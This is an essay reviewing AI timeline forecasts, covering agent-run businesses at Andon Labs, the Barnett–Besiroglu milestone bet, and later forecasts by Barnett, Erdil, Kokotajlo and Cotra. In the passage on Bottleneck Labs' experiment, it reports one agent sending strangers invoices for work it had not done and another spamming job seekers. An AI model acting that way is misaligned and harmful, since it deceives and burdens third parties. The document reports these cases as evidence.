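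Andon Labs, the startup that ran the shop with Anthropic, has since given agents larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm with a manager based on Google's Gemini and a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. After about four weeks the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, canned tomatoes that no dish used, and too much bread on some days and none on others. Andon Labs blamed the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When old orders dropped out of it, the agent lost track of them. The café still passed an inspection by the Swedish labor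 authorities (Fortune, 2026).

Memory was also a problem at Andon Market, the company's San Francisco shop, where the manager is Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, and agents like Luna have trouble acting without a prompt, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. A reporter who visited in September found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

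Two further experiments removed most of the human help. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and the researchers immediately canceled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time idle, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

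In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest models of late 2026 each started five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a payment system, web hosting and email. The agents had to think of a product, build a website and find customers, without human help and without sending unsolicited messages (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026).

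| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by profit over three days because it spent the least. According to Andon Labs, as reported in 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be most profitable. Claude's businesses ranked lower but at least found customers. Ranking by profit over such a short period rewards inaction, so it is a poor measure of who manages best.

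The losses are weak evidence against AI managers. Few people could invent a business and make it profitable in 77 hours, and neither experiment included human entrepreneurs for comparison. The false invoices, forgotten orders and long idle periods are stronger evidence, because an owner would not accept them from a human manager even in a short trial.

Models do far better in a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It must find suppliers, haggle with dishonest ones, cope with late deliveries and pay refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and the best score has been rising by about $820 a month. A model can therefore pursue one goal through thousands of steps. But the simulation supplies the machine, its location and a steady stream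 of customers, while the agents with real businesses had to find customers themselves. As with chess, success at a task with fixed rules and a clear score may not carry over to work that has neither.

### Long tasks and reliability

The agents could do the hard parts of a job but were not dependable at the routine ones. Landymore describes how the agent managing a Stockholm café set it up competently but then struggled with everyday ordering. Anthropic suspects that many of its own agents' mistakes happened because their training to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. It said the gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one was still wide.

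Such lapses add up, because a manager has to be right repeatedly. An agent that makes each decision correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 decisions without a mistake, assuming its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. This calculation overstates the problem, because real managers notice and undo many of their errors, but a small failure rate still matters more in a long job than in a short test.

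Agents do not necessarily get worse as a job goes on. Andon Labs found that the best models in its simulated vending business used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of declining performance. Fixed procedures can also prevent some errors. Anthropic compared its rule about checking costs and delivery times to the checklists that help employees in a human bureaucracy avoid common mistakes.

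In 2021 Barnett saw no current way to make a descendant of GPT-3 manage a corporation. Language models now do parts of that job in small businesses, including hiring staff, dealing with suppliers and setting prices, without a separate program designed for any of these tasks. None of the trials involved anything as large as a corporation, but there is now much less reason to share his doubt about generality. The comparison with chess also fails, because Deep Blue could not have run a café even badly. His later argument, that AI must become much more dependable before anyone lets it run a corporation, fits the evidence well. But Anthropic's shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks in less than a year, and the best score in the simulated vending business has kept rising. Unless that progress stalls, unreliability justifies adding years to a forecast, but not the decades that Barnett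 had to justify.

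## How Barnett's bet and the rival forecasts turned out

In April 2022, a year after the essay, Barnett offered to bet money on his long timelines. He made the offer with Tamay Besiroglu, another researcher who studied AI progress. They were replying to a LessWrong post that urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm and gave a better than 30% chance of "extremely dangerous" AI within three to seven years. Their post, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called that claim strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu named seven milestones and bet that AI developers would reach no more than one of them.

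### The odds and what they implied

Two readers accepted Barnett's bet. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds that developers would reach at least two milestones by the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the same prediction for the start of 2030.

In the 2030 bet, Helm-Burger stood to win $500 if at least two milestones were met in time and lose $1,500 otherwise, so the expected profit was positive only if the chance of winning was more than 75%. The 2026 bet was at even odds, so the same side needed a chance of more than 50%. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even. Barnett said when he took it that he would probably lose, but that it was worth taking at those odds.

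Commenters objected that these odds did not contradict the post. For someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance and is certain it would bring two milestones with it, the 2030 bet is worth taking only if two milestones are also about 64% likely without dangerous AI. The post made no claim about that case. Barnett replied that the milestones fell so far short of AGI that the post's author should find them much more likely than 30%, and that he had also offered even odds for 2026. His reply is reasonable, but a reader could still believe the post and turn down the 2030 bet.

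Anyone who expected a catastrophe, after which money would be worthless, also had little reason to take the bet. One commenter complained that a 33% return over eight years (less than 4% a year) was worse than an index fund.

Other readers thought the odds showed that Barnett and Besiroglu had short timelines. Barnett disagreed, because he saw "a huge gap" between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy. AI had been mastering benchmarks since 2012, and researchers had kept replacing them with harder ones. He chose benchmarks because people who expect a sudden takeoff and those who expect a gradual one could both accept them as signs of progress.

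### The seven milestones

Barnett soon lost confidence. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, had been 6.9%, but a few months after the offer a Google model solved about half of them. He downloaded the problems and found many so simple that an online calculator could do them. He also learned that the earlier record came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even point for each. In March 2023 he reviewed the whole list and was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been on almost every item.

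| Milestone | Barnett's verdict in March 2023 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Too easy, since guessing scores 25% | Average scores are well above 80%, but errors in the answer key leave the condition for every subject in doubt |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ FLOP, or one using $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Likely within 3.5 years if the trend continued | 10³⁰ FLOP not reached; $1 billion unclear |
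| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Reached in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS benchmark, at the first attempt | A bad test, because incorrect programs could pass | Probably within reach, but developers have moved on to harder tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Easier than he had been led to believe | Reached in July 2025 |
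| A robot that washes dishes, unloads a dishwasher and stacks the dishes at near-human speed | Still a sound prediction | Not shown to the bet's standard |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | The bar was too low | Not shown to the bet's standard |

One reader thought Barnett was now too critical of the MMLU milestone, because 80% was still a demanding target. Experts scored about 90% on the exam, but ordinary people scored only about 35%.

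The robot milestone allows errors, defined as anything likely to break a dish, in fewer than 1% of complete trials. Each trial must start from a natural arrangement of dishes, not one the robot's makers programmed in advance, and the robot may take at most 20% longer than a person. Robotics companies have released videos of humanoid robots unloading dishwashers, but the bet excludes any video or report that gives no failure rate.

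The driving milestone requires Tesla itself to publish an error rate for normal roads and weather that includes mistakes the person in the car prevented. Tesla's public safety figures count crashes, so they leave out serious mistakes that a driver corrected by braking in time, and even an excellent crash record wouldn't settle the bet. Barnett decided in 2023 that he had set this bar too low, because most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, but his original prediction has held up better than his second thoughts.

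The MATH and olympiad results are enough to decide both bets, however the doubtful cases are judged. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% on MATH in 2024, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad. Barnett conceded before either result, on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He said that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on December 23. Both paid, and one of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research.

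A commenter then argued that Barnett should accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. But developers could reach the milestones without building anything extremely dangerous, so that claim doesn't follow from the result, and the odds never contradicted it either. The result shows that Barnett had badly misjudged how soon AI would do well on the tests he picked.

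### What Barnett forecast afterwards

Barnett had already shortened his timelines by the time he conceded. In *Updating my AI timelines*, posted on December 5, 2022, he gave several reasons besides his smaller allowance for regulation. He had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one misunderstanding can spoil everything after it, but using ChatGPT persuaded him that this problem was no harder than ones they were beginning to solve. He attributed the change to his earlier ignorance, since he had tried GPT-3 but had never been good at writing prompts for it.

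He also thought he had underestimated the gains from larger training runs, and how quickly companies might raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion. He thought AI could speed up its own development, too. Almost everyone he knew of was moving to earlier dates, and he took that as evidence even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. Finally, he had built a forecasting model whose median date for transformative AI was 2037. He did not trust the model much, but he trusted it more than his earlier intuition that transformative AI would arrive much later.

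Barnett's median was ten years later than the model's because he added possible delays from regulation, unrelated catastrophes, and a 15% chance that he and others were fundamentally wrong about AI. Without these, he would have bet weakly on transformative AI arriving before 2039. The delays also explain why his median was so much later than the year he thought most likely, since a few very long delays make the median years later without moving the peak of the distribution.

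| Date of forecast | Event | Barnett's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, as he recalled it in 2023 | AI radically transforms the human condition | About 2070 |
| December 2022 | World output grows by over 30% in a year, or something equally significant happens | 2047, with about 2035 most likely |
| March 2023 | AI radically transforms the human condition | 2047, with about 2034 most likely |
| March 2023 | AI scores very highly on college exams | 2025, down from about 2030 |
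| March 2025 | US economic growth stays above 5% for a couple of years | 2035 to 2040 |
| March 2025 | AI becomes capable enough for 30% growth | 2035 to 2040, or somewhat earlier |
| March 2025 | Economic growth exceeds 30% a year | About 2045 or slightly later |

The 2025 figures come from a conversation between Erdil and Barnett, published when both worked at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They are Barnett's latest dated forecasts covered here. He called his median for 30% growth almost misleading. Even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run, he was only 70 to 80% sure that such growth would follow. If that figure is 75%, the chance of 30% growth reaches 50% only when the chance of such AI reaches two thirds, which is later than the median date for the AI itself.

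Between 2021 and the end of 2022, Barnett moved his forecast date for explosive growth about 23 years earlier. He hardly changed it over the next two years, even though AI improved a great deal.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say they are extremely bullish on what AI will be able to do, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is close to Barnett's forecast for the 5% threshold.

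### Erdil's longer forecast

In the same conversation, Ege Erdil put US growth above 5% about 35 years away, or around 2060. Barnett asked whether Erdil should revise his forecast further, since someone whose revisions all go in the same direction can predict the next one and should make it now. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to reveal a bias, although before he studied AI he might have put 30% growth 200 years away. He admitted that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue, and he gave more weight to revenue.

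Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, forecasts a different event, the full automation of remote work. His median was about 20 years away, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within 10 years. In the conversation published a month earlier, he had said it would take 30 years for AI to be able to do any job that can be done remotely, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

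Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. If it grew by the same dollar amount each quarter, it would need centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. At Nvidia's 2025 size, $20 trillion was about seven doublings away. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, all seven take about 26 years. As a precedent, he pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed sharply.

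Erdil's other main argument, about which skills AI lacks, draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people do effortlessly are harder for machines than things people find difficult. He explains this by evolution, which has refined skills that nearly everyone needs. Going from an average club chess player to a world champion took roughly 100,000 times more computing and software progress, a range far too wide for a skill that evolution had refined. He thinks mathematics is like chess, while carrying out a plan and adjusting it when something goes wrong is much more like walking. Models had improved far less at carrying out plans than at mathematics. Barnett had seen this himself when OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, kept getting stuck in loops on simple tasks.

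Erdil therefore expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaces. Using the same estimate of a brain's computing power as Cotra, he calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This is also a biological anchor, but for running AI instead of training it.

He also gives only about a 10% chance that AI research will speed up tenfold over the next decade without much more hardware, because researchers need experiments and data as well as ideas. He concedes that his arguments on this point are not very strong. The slowdown in revenue had not reached Anthropic by August 2026. Its annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), though the group expected that growth to slow soon.

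### Kokotajlo's shorter forecasts

In 2021, Kokotajlo published a story about how AI would develop through 2026. A skeptic went through it in the comments on *Updating my AI timelines*, and Kokotajlo added that he expected AI to be able to order a USB stick online by 2024. The skeptic doubted that anyone would give AI unsupervised control of money in that period. Operator's trouble with simple web tasks in early 2025 suggests that Kokotajlo's date was somewhat early. But by 2026 Andon Labs had given agents bank accounts and businesses to run, so the skeptic was wrong about the money. Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably overestimated how much AI propaganda would affect the public in only a few years.

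He has since forecast several different events. The figure for 2023 comes from *AI Timelines*, a dialogue in which Cotra gave 13 years for the same event and Erdil gave 40.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote | 2027 |
| January 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code | Late 2029 |
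| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | An AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's forecasts then lengthened, and by January 2026 he expected automated coding in late 2029. That is an easier milestone than the automation of nearly all remote jobs, which he had once expected by 2027. News articles gave the change a lot of attention, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) to correct what they saw as misunderstandings.

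The dates soon moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that AI was improving at long programming tasks faster than he had expected, and he moved his forecast date for automated coding more than a year earlier.

The August update relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, and that they would have to be about 20 times as fast before a company would choose AI over its engineers. The extra speed (the multiple minus one) would have to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, until about May 2028. Two other methods gave almost the same answer. The group also judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in "AI 2027".

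Less than three months later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup, five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027". Kokotajlo had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. He and his co-authors now expect fully automated AI research in 2027. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

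These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3-fold and threefold. It published quickly and warned of possible errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people are only now reacting to evidence they should have taken seriously months ago.

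Kokotajlo's dates and Barnett's also rest on different assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if developers went as fast as they technically could, while Barnett's 2047 date accounted for regulation and catastrophes. Kokotajlo is also forecasting what AI will be able to do, not how fast the economy will grow, so his 2027 date and Barnett's 2047 date could both be right.

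### What biological anchors got wrong

Barnett argued in 2022 that Cotra's hardware forecasts were too optimistic. Later reviewers have mostly criticized her assumption about how fast algorithms improve, which they found too pessimistic. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but newer estimates for language models suggest it happens about every eight months.

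Cotra's assumptions implied about 1.3 doublings a year, with 0.4 from cheaper computing, 0.4 from better algorithms and 0.5 from higher spending. Correcting that error with an eight-month halving time raises the contribution from algorithms to 1.5 and the total to 2.4. The progress she expected from 2025 to 2050 would then take less than 14 years, which moves her median to about 2039. This estimate is rough because it ignores her limits on how far prices could fall and algorithms could improve.

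Barnett's correction was much smaller. If the price of computing halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, progress slows by about 0.1 doublings a year, while the faster algorithms add 1.1. Even if he is right about hardware, Cotra's forecast would still be too late on balance.

Erdil's doubts about algorithmic progress apply here too. He argues that many important improvements work only in very large training runs, and that researchers need a lot of computing power to discover them. If so, algorithms would no longer improve at this rate once computing power stopped growing. Nobody can check Cotra's most important estimate, the amount of computation that transformative AI requires, because no such AI exists yet.

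Cotra's own forecasts have moved earlier as well. In the 2023 dialogue, she expected AI that could do nearly all remote jobs in 13 years, or by 2036. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By early March, METR estimated that a new Claude model could do this for tasks of about 12 hours, up from about five for the version released two and a half months before. The 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.
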